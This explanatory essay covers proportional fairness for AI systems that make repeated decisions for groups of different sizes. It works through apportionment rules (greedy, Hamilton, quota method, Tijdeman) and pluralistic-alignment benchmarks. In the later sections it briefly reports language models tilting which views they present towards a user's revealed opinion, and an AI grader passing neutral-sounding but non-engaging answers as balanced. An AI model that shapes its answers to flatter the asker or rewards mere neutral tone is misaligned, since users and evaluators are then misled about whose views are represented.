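# Temporal proportionality in AI systems that serve many groups

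## The question and the terms it needs

Temporal proportionality is the idea that when people who disagree must make many decisions together, each group should have influence roughly in proportion to its size. A group with a fifth of the members, for example, should have about a fifth of the influence. The idea comes from social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. It is related to the older problem of apportionment, which is how to divide the seats of a parliament among states or parties. It matters for AI because a single system may now make hundreds of decisions on behalf of many people.

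Suppose a residents' association of 100 members lets an AI system choose one item a week for a shared programme: a film, a talk or a repair workshop. Group A has 50 members, group B has 30 and group C has 20. Each week, everyone in a group wants the same item, and each group wants a different one. If the system always picks the item with the most supporters, it picks A's item every week. After 100 weeks, groups B and C, who make up half the association, have never had an item they wanted.

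*Perpetual Voting* (Lackner, 2020) introduced voting rules that take past decisions into account. It begins with five friends who dine together every week. Three prefer French food and two prefer Indian, so a weekly vote always sends them to French restaurants, though 60% French and 40% Indian would clearly be fairer. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (Chandak, Goel and Peters, 2024) makes the same point with a fixed bloc of 51% that decides everything. *Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting with Ranked Preferences* (Hazon, Schmerler and Teh, 2026) applies it to the training of language models. In its example, half of the annotators always prefer the most concise response, a third the most detailed and a sixth the most cautious. If the developers train on the most popular response to each prompt, the model learns only from the annotators who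 prefer concise responses.

Giving each group a weight equal to its share of the residents does not help. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) models an assistant with several users as a system that picks the action with the highest weighted sum of the users' utilities, within limits set by authority and access rules. If the three groups of residents have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and each group gets utility 1 from its own item and 0 from any other, the items score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and A still wins every week.

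Averaging people's judgements can fail in the same way. *The End Justifies the Mean* (Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) studies rules that rank items by a weighted sum of their features. The usual way to merge several such rules is to average their weights, counting each group in proportion to its size. If 60% of people hold one set of weights and 40% hold the exact opposite, the average is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 times the majority's weights. Multiplying every score by 0.2 leaves the order unchanged, so the merged rule ranks everything just as the majority does, even though the average counts the minority in full.

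### Two ways to be proportional

One answer is to make every decision proportional. If the weekly programme had ten places, A would fill five, B three and C two every week. A single place can't be divided, so the system would have to draw lots, with a 50% chance for A, 30% for B and 20% for C.

The other answer is to make only the total proportional. A single week may go entirely to one group, as long as A gets about 50 items, B about 30 and C about 20 over 100 weeks.

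A system can meet one of these standards and fail the other. A fresh lottery each week always gives C its due chance, yet C has about an 11% chance (0.8^10) of getting no item in a given ten weeks. If the system instead gives A the first 50 weeks, B the next 30 and C the last 20, the totals are exactly proportional at week 100, but C has waited 80 weeks. Anyone defining a cumulative standard must therefore specify whether to count once at the end or after every decision. *Temporal Fairness in Multiwinner Voting*, a survey of the field by Elkind, Obraztsova and Teh (2023), separates standards for the whole period from standards for each step or interval, and adds another kind that limits how long anyone may wait between wins.

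Baharav and colleagues compare the two answers for a fixed ranking rule applied to successive batches of items. A camp with 30% of the population should agree with at least 30% of the pairwise comparisons in the rankings, either on average over many batches ("long-run") or within each batch ("per-batch"). They prove that a fixed rule can meet the long-run standard, given a symmetry assumption about the items and leaving aside special cases. No fixed rule of this kind can meet the per-batch standard exactly, though the gap shrinks quickly as the batches grow.

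### Shares, wins and deficits

A *decision* is one choice the system makes, here one week's item. A group's *share* is the fraction of the influence due to it in a decision: 0.2 for C. A *win* is a decision whose outcome the group approves, or one that the rule allots to it. The *running total* sets a group's wins so far against the sum of its shares so far, and the *deficit* is the difference:

deficit = (sum of shares so far) − (wins so far).

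A negative deficit is a surplus. In *Online Proportional Apportionment*, Cembrano, Correa and colleagues (2025) track the same quantities for political parties, with votes in place of shares and seats in place of wins.

Under the most-popular-item rule, C's deficit after 100 weeks is 20 − 0 = 20. B's is 30, and A has a surplus of 50. Here is a ten-week sequence that does better:

| Week | Winner | A's deficit | B's deficit | C's deficit |
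|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | −0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 2 | B | 0.0 | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | C | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| 4 | A | 0.0 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| 5 | A | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| 6 | B | 0.0 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| 7 | A | −0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 8 | C | 0.0 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| 9 | B | 0.5 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| 10 | A | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

No group is ever more than half an item ahead or behind, and after ten weeks all groups are level. Each row adds up to zero because the shares add up to one every week and exactly one group wins, so the total deficit always equals the total surplus.

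That last fact depends on the groups wanting different things. Most work on voting over a series of decisions uses an *approval ballot*, on which each voter marks every option he or she accepts. Lackner counts a past decision as a win for a voter if the voter approved the chosen option, and calls the number of wins the voter's satisfaction. If C's members also accept the gardening talk that A wants, a week with that talk is a win for both groups, and the deficits no longer cancel. A system that looks for such overlaps can leave everybody better off than their shares alone would suggest.

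Ballots that rank the options are harder to use because a ranking does not show which options the annotator finds acceptable. Hazon and colleagues point out that an annotator may like her second choice nearly as much as her first on one prompt and not at all on the next.

### What the system knows about the future

How well a system can balance its decisions among groups over time depends on the information it has in advance. Hazon and colleagues distinguish three cases. An *offline* rule has everyone's preferences for every decision before making the first. A *semi-online* rule has the number of decisions in advance, but receives the preferences one decision at a time. An *online* rule also receives the preferences one decision at a time, but has no advance information about when the series will end.

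For the residents, the problem would be offline if everyone filled in a year's ballots in January. Teh (2026) gives a closely parallel example in *Full Justified Representation in Temporal Voting*, where an AI assistant plans a week of activities for a group after each person has marked what they would enjoy on each day. If the residents' programme is set to run for 52 weeks but the ballots arrive weekly, the problem is semi-online. If the ballots arrive weekly and no one knows when the programme will end, the problem is online. Even in the table above, an unexpected end after week 9 would leave A half an item short.

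Long-running AI systems will often be in the online position. One reason, given in *Online Temporal Voting* (2026) for systems where trained models vote on people's behalf, is that people may want to revise their models' instructions as their opinions change. Cembrano and colleagues allow for a harder case, in which the shares also arrive one decision at a time and may depend on earlier choices. The association could easily face this case, because members of C who are disappointed by the system's decisions may resign, which would reduce C's share.

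### An AI system as a voting rule

All of this vocabulary comes from elections and committees, and one might doubt that it fits a chatbot. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, argue that it does. They treat a deployed AI system as a function *f*. It takes an input *X* together with the stated preferences *P₁, …, Pₙ* of *n* stakeholders, and it returns an outcome *Y*:

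*f*(*X*, *P₁*, …, *Pₙ*) = *Y*.

When *X* is fixed, *f* has the form of a voting rule, since it uses everybody's preferences to select one outcome from many. The paper's example is a chatbot that helps secondary school students find a university course. The educational authorities want it to cover public and private institutions, parents' associations want scholarships and admission requirements, and eight educational institutions each want their own agenda to feature prominently. A student who likes video games asks what to study, and the chatbot replies with the top three computer science degrees in the country. In the residents' case, *X* is the question of what to put on this week, the *P*s are the members' wishes and *Y* is the item chosen.

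The model is deliberately minimal. It does not count the company that controls *f* as a stakeholder. It also allows a stated preference to be just a sentence of ordinary language, from which another model must infer which outcomes the stakeholder prefers. A system that counts wins this way relies on its own guesses about who won. Bachmann and colleagues acknowledge that many present systems ignore stakeholders' preferences or have no way to receive them, which they consider arguably worse than dictatorship as voting theorists define it.

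They add time by making *X*, the *P*s and *Y* sequences. Their standard of group fairness is that a group that makes up x% of the stakeholders, "appropriately weighted", should be able to influence at least x% of all decisions.

This is the cumulative reading of proportionality. The percentage counts decisions, so C must influence at least 20 weeks in 100, and any 20 will do. A per-decision standard would instead set C's share of each week's choice. If slight influence counted, a system could meet the cumulative standard by letting every group tilt every choice very slightly, because each group would then influence 100% of decisions. "Influence" therefore has to mean something close to a win.

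On that understanding, A, B and C are entitled to at least 50, 30 and 20 weeks, which add up to 100. If no item pleases two groups, each group must therefore get exactly its minimum. The standard doesn't specify when to count, though. The sequence that made C wait 80 weeks passes at week 100 but fails badly at week 80. Bachmann and colleagues say that the exact formulation depends on the form of the preferences, the mechanism and the setting, and much of the theory consists of working out those formulations.

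A language model may also fail to follow a rule that has been written down for it. Yang and colleagues tested 26 models on requests from several users at once, with instructions about whose requests took priority. When the requests conflicted, GPT-5.6-Sol's accuracy in carrying out instructions fell from 94.2% to 86.8%, and GLM-5.3's from 94.2% to 91.2%. These tests are only indirect evidence here because they used a ranking of authority, with no proportional shares or running total, though keeping to a ranking looks like the easier task.

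### Where the shares come from

The theorems take the shares as given. Baharav and colleagues use each camp's fraction of the population as an input, and Yang and colleagues call their priority weights "externally specified". A proof that a rule will give C 20 weeks in 100 cannot establish that 20 is the right number, and there are several candidates for the right number.

A group's share is usually based on headcount. *In This Apportionment Lottery, the House Always Wins* (Gölz, Peters and Procaccia, 2022) gives the example of New York, which had 6.105% of the United States population in 2020 and was therefore entitled to 26.56 of the 435 seats in the House of Representatives. Lackner calculates shares from ballots instead of a census. In each decision, he credits a voter with the fraction of the electorate that can agree on some option the voter approves. A member of C is credited with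 0.2 a week while C votes together, but 0.1 if C splits evenly between two items. Counting members and counting ballots can therefore give different shares.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010), in *Democracy and Proportionality*, hold instead that power in any decision should be proportional to individual stakes, by which they mean how far the options affect a person's interests, not how strongly the person feels. Equal votes are then right only when stakes are roughly equal. When stakes are plainly unequal, they argue, equal power lets people with little to lose impose heavy losses on a minority. Suppose one week's decision is about late concerts under C's windows, and each member of C has three times as much at stake as anyone else. The weights become 50, 30 and 60, and C's share rises from 20% to about 43%. The argument is strong, but the approach has two drawbacks for the association: somebody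 must measure the stakes, and the shares will change from week to week.

Equal weight per group would give A, B and C a third each, so a member of C would count two and a half times as much as a member of A. A could also manipulate this rule by splitting into two groups, which would raise its share of the total from a third to a half.

There are positions in between, such as weighting each group by the square root of its size, which would give the residents' groups about 42%, 32% and 26%. In *On the Democratic Weights of Nations*, Kurz, Maaser and Napel (2015) find that when delegates vote for groups of different sizes, these weights give every individual equal influence, but only if individual preferences are independent and follow the same distribution everywhere. They also find that proportional weights soon become the right rule once opinion divides along group lines. The residents' opinions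 divide completely along group lines, so this finding favours 50%, 30% and 20%.

People can also set shares by role. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) built an algorithm with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh organisation that passes donated food to charities, and asked participants how much each kind of stakeholder should count. On average, they gave 46% of the voting power to the organisation's staff, 24% to the charities, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Nearly everyone, including the donors themselves, put donors last or joint last because their involvement ends once the food leaves the door. The three staff members who took part therefore held nearly half the votes, more than a headcount would have given them. The algorithm used the votes to produce a new ranking for each donation and kept no record of who had prevailed before, so 46% of the votes did not guarantee the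 staff 46% of the outcomes.

Bachmann and colleagues think the weights should be chosen democratically, for instance by a deliberative council with expert advice, so that developers cannot cite technical reasons to override stakeholders. Under this approach, the residents would agree on weights of 50, 30 and 20 before the system chooses its first item.

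## Proportional influence in every single decision

Once the residents have agreed on shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, the simplest way to honour them is to apply them again every week. How to do that depends on what the association is deciding.

Some outcomes are divisible. If the association has £1,000 a week to spend, A's projects can have £500, B's £300 and C's £200. Other outcomes consist of separate places, such as slots in a programme or names on a list. If there are *H* places and a group's share is *s*, the group's *quota* is *s* × *H*. *Local quota* requires that the group receive this number rounded down or up. When there is a single indivisible choice, only the chances of winning can be shared in proportion, as in the weekly lottery described earlier. Apportionment theorists call this ex ante proportionality.

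### What local quota guarantees

With ten places a week, the quotas are whole numbers, so local quota determines how many places each group gets. With one place, the quotas are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and each can be rounded down to 0 or up to 1. The system may therefore give the place to any of the three groups each week. A rule that always picks A's item satisfies local quota every week, because it rounds A's quota up and the others down. A rule that always picks C's item does too. For a single choice, local quota rules out only absurd outcomes, such as giving the place to a group whose share is zero.

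The same thing happens with several places if there are enough groups. In the university chatbot example, eight institutions want to appear in answers that list three degrees. If they have equal shares, each has a quota of 3/8, so the chatbot could list the same three institutions in every conversation and never mention the other five. Bachmann and colleagues would call it a breach of temporal fairness if a university with suitable courses were repeatedly missing, but checking each list separately against local quota would not detect that breach.

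Local quota guarantees each group the whole-number part of its quota. Because every method that meets local quota must give out this part, Cembrano and colleagues simplify their model by setting it aside and studying only the remaining fractions. The guarantee is worth much more to large groups than to small ones. New York's quota was 26.56 House seats and it got 26, a shortfall of about 2%, while a group with a quota of 0.8 can get nothing.

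### Four places a week

Suppose the programme has four places a week, so that the quotas for A, B and C are 2.0, 1.2 and 0.8. One way to round them is the method of largest remainders, which Alexander Hamilton proposed for the House in the 1790s. Each group first receives the whole-number part of its quota, which gives A two places, B one and C none. The remaining place goes to C, because its remaining fraction of 0.8 is larger than B's 0.2. A therefore gets two places, B one and C one, and the result is the same every week because the shares don't change.

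| Group | Quota per week | Places per week | Due after 100 weeks | Received | Range that local quota allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 2 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| B | 1.2 | 1 | 120 | 100 | 100 to 200 |
| C | 0.8 | 1 | 80 | 100 | 0 to 100 |

Each week's allocation meets local quota, yet B ends up 20 places short and C 20 places ahead. B has 50% more members than C but receives the same number of places. The weekly error is only a fifth of a place, but it always falls on B, so B's deficit after *t* weeks is 0.2 × *t* places. Gölz and colleagues point out the same danger for a state with a constant quota of 1.5 seats, which might receive one seat in every apportionment and so get only two thirds of its quota.

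The last column of the table shows how weak the constraint is. Local quota would also allow the system to give B two places and C none every week, which would leave C with no places after 100 weeks.

A better sequence uses the split 2, 1, 1 for four weeks and 2, 2, 0 in the fifth. Over those five weeks B receives six places and C four, exactly what they are due, and every week still meets local quota. But the system can only switch splits in the fifth week if it keeps a record of the earlier ones. Someone who insists on proportionality in each decision may also object to the fifth week, because C, a fifth of the association, gets no places.

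Rounding by largest remainder also makes small changes in membership matter too much. If A keeps its 50 members and C shrinks to 13, the quotas of B and C are 1.48 and 0.52, and C still gets a place every week. If one more member moves from C to B, the quotas become 1.52 and 0.48, so B gets two places every week and C gets none. Small changes can also decide seats in the US House, although it now uses a different method. New York lost its 27th seat in 2020 and, according to Gölz and colleagues, would have kept it with 89 more residents. They propose a lottery instead. With the membership before C shrank, giving C an 80% chance of the fourth place and B a 20% chance would make each group's expected number of places equal its quota, and one member's move would change that number by only 0.04.

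### Several views in one answer

Written answers look more promising, because a paragraph can include more than one opinion. Most of the vocabulary for this case comes from *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024), which distinguishes three ways a language model can reflect disagreement. An *Overton pluralistic* model sets out all the reasonable answers to a question. An answer counts as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. The name refers to the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. A *steerably pluralistic* model takes on a particular perspective when asked and represents it faithfully. A *distributionally pluralistic* model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

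*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates three kinds of pluralism with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. Half the residents want a broad expansion, 30% want an expansion with exemptions, and 20% want to keep the present access. An Overton pluralistic answer describes all three positions. A steerable model told to prioritize access for people with limited mobility argues from that priority. A distributional model gives one position per answer, choosing the first 50% of the time, the second 30%, and the third 20%.

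Distributional pluralism works like the lottery, with the model's random sampling in place of the draw. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that it suits a simulated opinion survey better than an assistant whose behaviour has to be predictable. A model can also match a group closely overall and still leave out an answer that some members would choose. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, members of a subgroup choose three answers with frequencies of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, while the model predicts 0.7, 0.3 and 0. The usual measure of distance, half the sum of the absolute differences, is only 0.1, yet the model never gives the answer that one member in ten would choose. Steerable pluralism gives each user a separate outcome, so it doesn't help residents who have to watch the same film.

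That leaves Overton pluralism as the closest thing to dividing an outcome, but it isn't proportional as Sorensen and colleagues define it, because whether a view belongs in the answer doesn't depend on how many people hold it. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) scores an answer by the share of people's distinct viewpoints that it represents. Poole-Dayan and colleagues asked Americans whether the government should impose stricter gun control or protect broad gun rights, and found six viewpoints. About 61% of participants wanted stricter laws and about 5% held a mixed position. An answer that represented only those two views would score 2/6, or 0.33. They also offer a version that weights each view by the number of people who hold it, which would give the same answer a score of about 0.66.

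If views are weighted equally, splitting one perspective into two can increase its influence, as Wu and Bodhwani note. Equal weight per group has the same flaw. Weighting views by prevalence avoids this, but then omitting a small group barely lowers coverage. Wu and Bodhwani also recommend measuring *validity*, the proportion of views in an answer that people support, because a model could otherwise improve its coverage by listing every position it can generate.

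Developers have adopted different standards for balance, and the one closest to a division by shares is in the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, in which OpenAI (2025) describes how its models should behave. On topics with several perspectives, the assistant should present the strongest arguments for each and "allocate attention proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support". The Model Spec gives no formula for this, and the two criteria can conflict, since a popular view may have little evidence behind it. Sorensen and colleagues warn that a model that presents many views may create a false balance between strong and weak ones, and the evidence criterion does address that danger. On value questions such as car-free streets, however, evidence settles less, and it is unclear whether "acceptance" should mean acceptance in the city, the country or the world.

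Anthropic aims for equality instead. In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), the company says it wants its model to treat opposing political viewpoints with equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis. It tested this by comparing answers to 1,350 pairs of requests, each pair taking opposite sides of the same topic. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% for even-handedness and Llama 4 scored 66%. These scores measure balance across the two answers, each of which may be entirely one-sided. The company separately measured how often a single answer acknowledged the opposing view, and the highest figure for any model was 46%. Many of the requests were for a persuasive essay or an argument for one side, which makes the low figure less of a concern.

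OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) measures bias within individual answers. One of its five measures is "asymmetric coverage", which means stressing one perspective or omitting others where several are legitimate and the user has not asked for one side. OpenAI tested its models on about 500 questions across 100 topics and found this to be one of the three most common forms of bias. The measure penalises omission and uneven emphasis, but neither it nor Anthropic's measure tests whether a view held by 30% of people gets about 30% of the attention.

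Training affects how much variety a single answer contains. Sorensen and colleagues reported early evidence that standard alignment training makes models less distributionally pluralistic. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* offers a more favourable explanation: trained models write longer answers that combine much of what the untrained model would have spread over several. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train even fairly small models to set out several views. However, *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* reports that models cover fewer of the views in a debate once users have revealed their own. A member of A and a member of C who ask the same question may therefore get different selections of views, each tilted towards the person asking.

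### When a blend serves nobody

Whether dividing an outcome is worthwhile depends on how much a group values getting part of what it wants. Let *u*(*x*) be the value to a group of getting a fraction *x* of what it wants, with *u*(0) = 0 and *u*(1) = 1. If the system divides every outcome, a group with share *s* gets a value of *u*(*s*) each time. If the group gets the whole outcome in a fraction *s* of the decisions, by lot or by turns, it gets an average value of *s*. Division is better for the group when *u*(*s*) is greater than *s*, and worse when it is smaller.

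Splitting money by share is usually better than taking turns with it, because the first pounds do the most good. If *u*(*x*) is the square root of *x*, C's 20% of the budget is worth 0.45 to it, more than twice what it would get on average from having the whole budget one week in five. By contrast, dividing a two-hour evening by share gives 60 minutes of A's film, 36 minutes of B's talk and 24 minutes of C's repair workshop. If all three are cut short and each is worthless unless it runs to the end, *u* is zero for every group.

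A compromise differs from a row of fragments because it is a separate option that may have its own supporters. In the car-free streets example, expansion with exemptions lies between the other two positions. If people on both sides can accept it, everyone wins; otherwise, only the 30% who already wanted it do. In the gun-control case, only about one participant in twenty chose the mixed position first, so an answer recommending it could leave almost everyone unrepresented while sounding moderate.

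Poole-Dayan and colleagues provide the best evidence on whether balanced-sounding answers satisfy people. They recruited 1,208 Americans, chosen to match the population by age, gender, ethnicity and party, and gave each three questions from a set of 60. Participants wrote down their own view, voted on other people's statements, and rated how well answers from eight models represented their perspective. The researchers used the votes to group participants by viewpoint, and counted a viewpoint as covered if its holders gave an average rating of at least 4 out of 5. The models scored between 0.35 and 0.41. Covering only one viewpoint per question would have scored 0.17, so the models' answers did satisfy people with several different viewpoints.

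The models compare much less favorably when the results are weighted by the number of people. They averaged 0.48, whereas an answer that satisfied only the largest group on each question would have scored 0.52. Only DeepSeek V3 scored higher than that. Most of the models represented more viewpoints than such an answer would have, but fewer people. Poole-Dayan and colleagues caution that ratings within large groups may be noisier and so less likely to reach the threshold. The eight models, which include GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are also out of date.

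Poole-Dayan and colleagues observe that a model can seem neutral by giving one centrist or generic answer that leaves out minority views. Across seven models, those with better coverage of views tended to be the ones that other raters had judged more slanted, though a correlation of −0.41 in so small a sample could easily be chance. Automated graders can also mistake a neutral tone for balance. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* records that GPT-5, acting as a grader, sometimes passed a pair of answers as even-handed when one of them sounded helpful and neutral but did not engage with the request. Many users do like a neutral tone. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes research by the political economist Andrew Hall and two co-authors, who found that a small change in the instructions made many models more neutral and that more users trusted the result.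 But trust is different from representation, since a reader may trust an answer that never mentions her own view.

Setting out several views also works only when the reader makes the decision. A system that has to book Friday's event can describe the film, the talk and the workshop fairly, but it still has to book one of them. OpenAI's Model Spec gives a small example in which a user insists that the assistant pick a side in a debate, and the approved reply is to flip an imaginary coin and announce the result. This replaces attention in proportion to acceptance with an even lottery, in which a position that 20% of people hold gets the same chance as one that 80% hold.

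## Proportional totals when group shares stay fixed

When only one item fits on Friday and nobody wants a blend, the residents can still respect shares of 50%, 30% and 20% by tracking from week to week how often each group gets its choice. Most of what we know about this comes from apportionment theory, because allocating parliamentary seats one at a time is the same problem. Each decision corresponds to a seat, each group to a state or party, and the number of decisions so far to the total number of seats.

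An apportionment method is *house monotone* if adding a seat to the house never takes a seat away from anyone. Parliaments have used methods that lack this property. A series of decisions has it automatically, because in week 7 nobody can take back the film that the residents watched in week 6. Cembrano and colleagues point out that when the shares never change, a rule for making decisions one by one is equivalent to a house-monotone apportionment method.

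*Cumulative quota* is the standard to aim for. It requires that after every decision, each group's wins equal the sum of its shares so far, rounded down or up. After seven weeks C is due 1.4 wins, so it must have one or two. After ten weeks it is due 2 and must have exactly 2. Equivalently, every group's deficit must stay strictly between −1 and 1. Giving A the first 50 weeks, B the next 30 and C the last 20 violates cumulative quota in the second week, when A has two wins but is due one.

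### The greedy rule

The simplest way to keep the deficits small is the *greedy rule*, which gives each decision to the group that is furthest behind. Before each decision, the system adds each group's share to its deficit. It then gives the decision to the group with the largest deficit and subtracts 1 from that deficit. The table shows the residents' deficits just before each decision, with ties going to A.

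| Week | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | A |
| 2 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | B |
| 3 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.6 | C |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.2 | −0.2 | A |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 | A |
| 6 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | B |
| 7 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | A |
| 8 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | C |
| 9 | 0.5 | 0.7 | −0.2 | B |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | A |

The result is A B C A A B A C B A, the sequence that kept every group within half an item of its proportional share. The only tie is in week 5. B loses it to A but wins week 6.

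The logician Gottlob Frege proposed a precursor of the greedy rule in a draft election law, probably written in 1918 and found by a librarian in Jena in 1998. Under his proposal, votes for losing candidates carry over to the next election, while the winner gives up some of the votes he has accumulated. *A Mathematical Analysis of an Election System Proposed by Gottlob Frege* (Harrenstein, Lackner and Lackner, 2020) identifies a flaw in the size of this deduction. Frege set it at the average score of all the candidates, which starts low and rises, so strong candidates who win early give up fewer votes. With ten voters split 5, 3 and 2, his rule gives the three candidates six, three and one of the first ten terms. The deduction eventually settles, but in Frege's own examples this takes 184 elections, or 920 years at one election every five years. Fixing the deduction from the start at the number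 of votes cast in one election removes the unfairness and turns Frege's rule into the greedy rule.

With fixed shares, the greedy sequence eventually repeats. Huang and Tian (2026), in *Primitive periods in greedy chip-firing games*, study a family of rules that track deficits in this way. Let *Q* be the smallest number of decisions after which every group is due a whole number of wins, which is 10 for the residents. Any cycle that such a rule settles into has length *Q*, and each group wins exactly its due within that cycle. The choice of rule affects only the order of the wins. For example, if the system compares deficits without first adding the current week's shares, the residents get A B C A B A C A B A, which has the same totals.

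The greedy rule also reaches such a cycle from any starting point, so the association could adopt it late. But if A had won everything for 100 weeks, it would have a surplus of 50, and the rule would give it nothing for about the next 100 weeks. A might reasonably object to correcting the old system's mistakes that quickly, but the goal of proportional totals alone gives no reason to do it more slowly.

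### Why Hamilton's method cannot run online

Hamilton's method of largest remainders also rounds each group's proportional share up or down, but it has a problem when the total number of seats grows. For example, an association might have 120 members, split into groups of 80, 29 and 11.

| Decisions | Exact dues | Hamilton | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.00, 1.45, 0.55 | 4, 1, 1 | 4, 1, 1 |
| 7 | 4.67, 1.69, 0.64 | 5, 2, 0 | 4, 2, 1 |

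With six decisions, one is left over after rounding down, and it goes to the smallest group, which has the largest remainder (0.55, against 0.45 for the next largest). With seven, two are left over. All three remainders have grown, but the smallest group's has grown least and is now the lowest, so both leftover decisions go to the larger groups. The smallest group therefore loses its only win when a decision is added. A system that decides week by week can't follow Hamilton's method here, because it would have to cancel an event that has already taken place. Cembrano and colleagues use these shares to show that the greedy rule and Hamilton's method differ, even though both favour the group furthest behind.

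American politicians encountered the problem after the census of 1880. The chief clerk of the Census Office calculated Hamilton apportionments for every House size from 275 to 350 and found that Alabama would lose a seat when the House grew from 299 members to 300. This became known as the *Alabama paradox*. According to Gölz and colleagues, it reappeared in 1900, to the disadvantage of Colorado and Maine. One congressman called it an "atrocity" in debate, and Congress abandoned Hamilton's method in 1911. In *Apportionment Schemes and the Quota Method*, Balinski and Young (1977) conclude from this that any acceptable method must be house monotone. They were replying to a critic who saw "no real reason" for the requirement and wanted to minimise inequity instead. The critic's view is at least arguable for a parliament, where a new apportionment can replace the old one outright, but decisions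 that people have already lived with can't be replaced in this way.

### More than three groups

Harrenstein and colleagues prove that the greedy rule always satisfies cumulative quota for two or three groups. With more groups, the rule still never gives a group more wins than its due rounded up. So whenever every group is due a whole number of wins, each has exactly that number, because no group can have more than its due and the totals must match. But a group can fall below its due rounded down. With four groups of 1,001, 1,000, 115 and 26 members, the second group is due 14.006 wins after 30 decisions and has 13.

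A five-group example from Cembrano and colleagues shows more clearly what goes wrong. An association of 300 has three large groups of 98 members and two small groups of 3. Each large group is due 49/150 of a win per decision, and each small group 1/100. Under the greedy rule, one small group wins decision 22 and the other wins decision 41, which leaves the large groups with 13 wins each. One of them wins decision 42. By decision 43, each large group is due 43 × 49/150 ≈ 14.05 wins, so each must have at least 14. Two of them still have 13, and only one can win decision 43.

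The greedy rule let both small groups win too early. The three large groups needed 14 wins each, or 42 of the first 43 decisions, which left room for at most one small group to win by then. Each small group was further behind than the large groups when it won, but the rule ignores how much faster the large groups fall behind.

The failure is small. The unlucky group's deficit is 1.05, when it should have been below 1, and the group wins the next decision. In general, Harrenstein and colleagues show that with *m* groups, where *m* is at least four, a group never falls more than (*m* − 3)/2 wins, rounded up, below its due rounded down. For four or five groups, this limit is one win. The greedy rule does worse when the shares keep changing.

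An association that wants cumulative quota without exceptions can have it for any number of groups. The mathematicians Michel Balinski and Peyton Young introduced the *quota method* in the 1970s, and it works seat by seat:

1. Rule out every group that would exceed its due, rounded up, if it won this decision.
2. Among the rest, choose the group with the largest value of size ÷ (wins so far + 1).

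These instructions include only the upper limit, but the method always respects the lower one too, a fact that *The Census and the Second Law* (2017) rightly calls not obvious. If ties go to the larger group, the residents get A B A C A B A B A C. The totals are again five, three and two, but C gets its two items in weeks 4 and 10, instead of weeks 3 and 8 under the greedy rule.

Dividing by wins plus one favours large groups, so small groups often have to wait until the first step has ruled the large ones out. Balinski and Young accept that their method rounds large states up more often than small ones, and call this an "unavoidable" consequence of their fairness principles. They prove that theirs is the only method that keeps quota, is house monotone and satisfies a condition they call consistency. Consistency means that the choice between two groups depends only on their own sizes and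 wins, and their version applies only when neither group is at its upper limit.

So the bias is unavoidable only for someone who insists on that last condition. Many other methods keep quota and are house monotone, and *Quotatone Apportionment Methods* gives a simple characterisation of them all. One comes from a different literature. Berthé, Carton and colleagues (2024), in *A dynamical view of Tijdeman's solution of the chairman assignment problem*, describe a union of states that must choose a chairman every year, so that each state's total stays close to its weight. In 1980 the number theorist Robert Tijdeman gave a rule for this that can run online. For *n* groups, it sets a limit

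*L* = 1 − 1/(2*n* − 2),

which is 3/4 for three groups and 7/8 for five. A group is eligible for a decision if winning it would not push the group's surplus above *L*. Among the eligible groups, the rule picks the one whose deficit would reach *L* soonest if it kept losing. With a deficit of *x* and a share of *s*, that takes (*L* − *x*)/*s* decisions. The division by *s* brings in the speed that the greedy rule ignores.

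Tijdeman's rule keeps every deficit and surplus within *L*. Since *L* is less than 1, the rule satisfies cumulative quota. No rule can guarantee a smaller limit for all possible shares, even one that sets the whole sequence in advance. So when the shares are fixed, deciding one step at a time does not worsen the worst-case limit.

These rules treat a small group differently. In the association of 300, each group of 3 is due half a win by decision 50 and a full win by decision 100.

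| Rule | Decisions at which the small groups first win | Cumulative quota |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 22 and 41 | Fails at decision 43 |
| Tijdeman | 34 and 83 | Kept |
| Quota method | 52 and 98 | Kept |

All three rules give each small group one win in the first 100 decisions. If the series might stop early, the order of the wins matters a lot, and the quota method is hard to recommend for small groups. The greedy rule is the easiest to explain, and for three groups it is no worse than the other two. For more than three groups with fixed shares, Tijdeman's rule has the best guarantee.

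### When group sizes are re-estimated

Shares come from headcounts, and headcounts contain mistakes. Suppose the residents discover after week 100 that the membership list had always left out five members of C. The true sizes were 50, 30 and 25, so C was due 23.8 wins and has had 20. If the system applies the corrected shares to the whole period, the greedy rule gives C the next five weeks. After week 105 the totals are 50, 30 and 25, and everyone is level. A and B have had to wait, but only for the group whose count went up. (If the five had joined in week 100, the old shares would have been right for the old decisions, and C would be owed nothing.)

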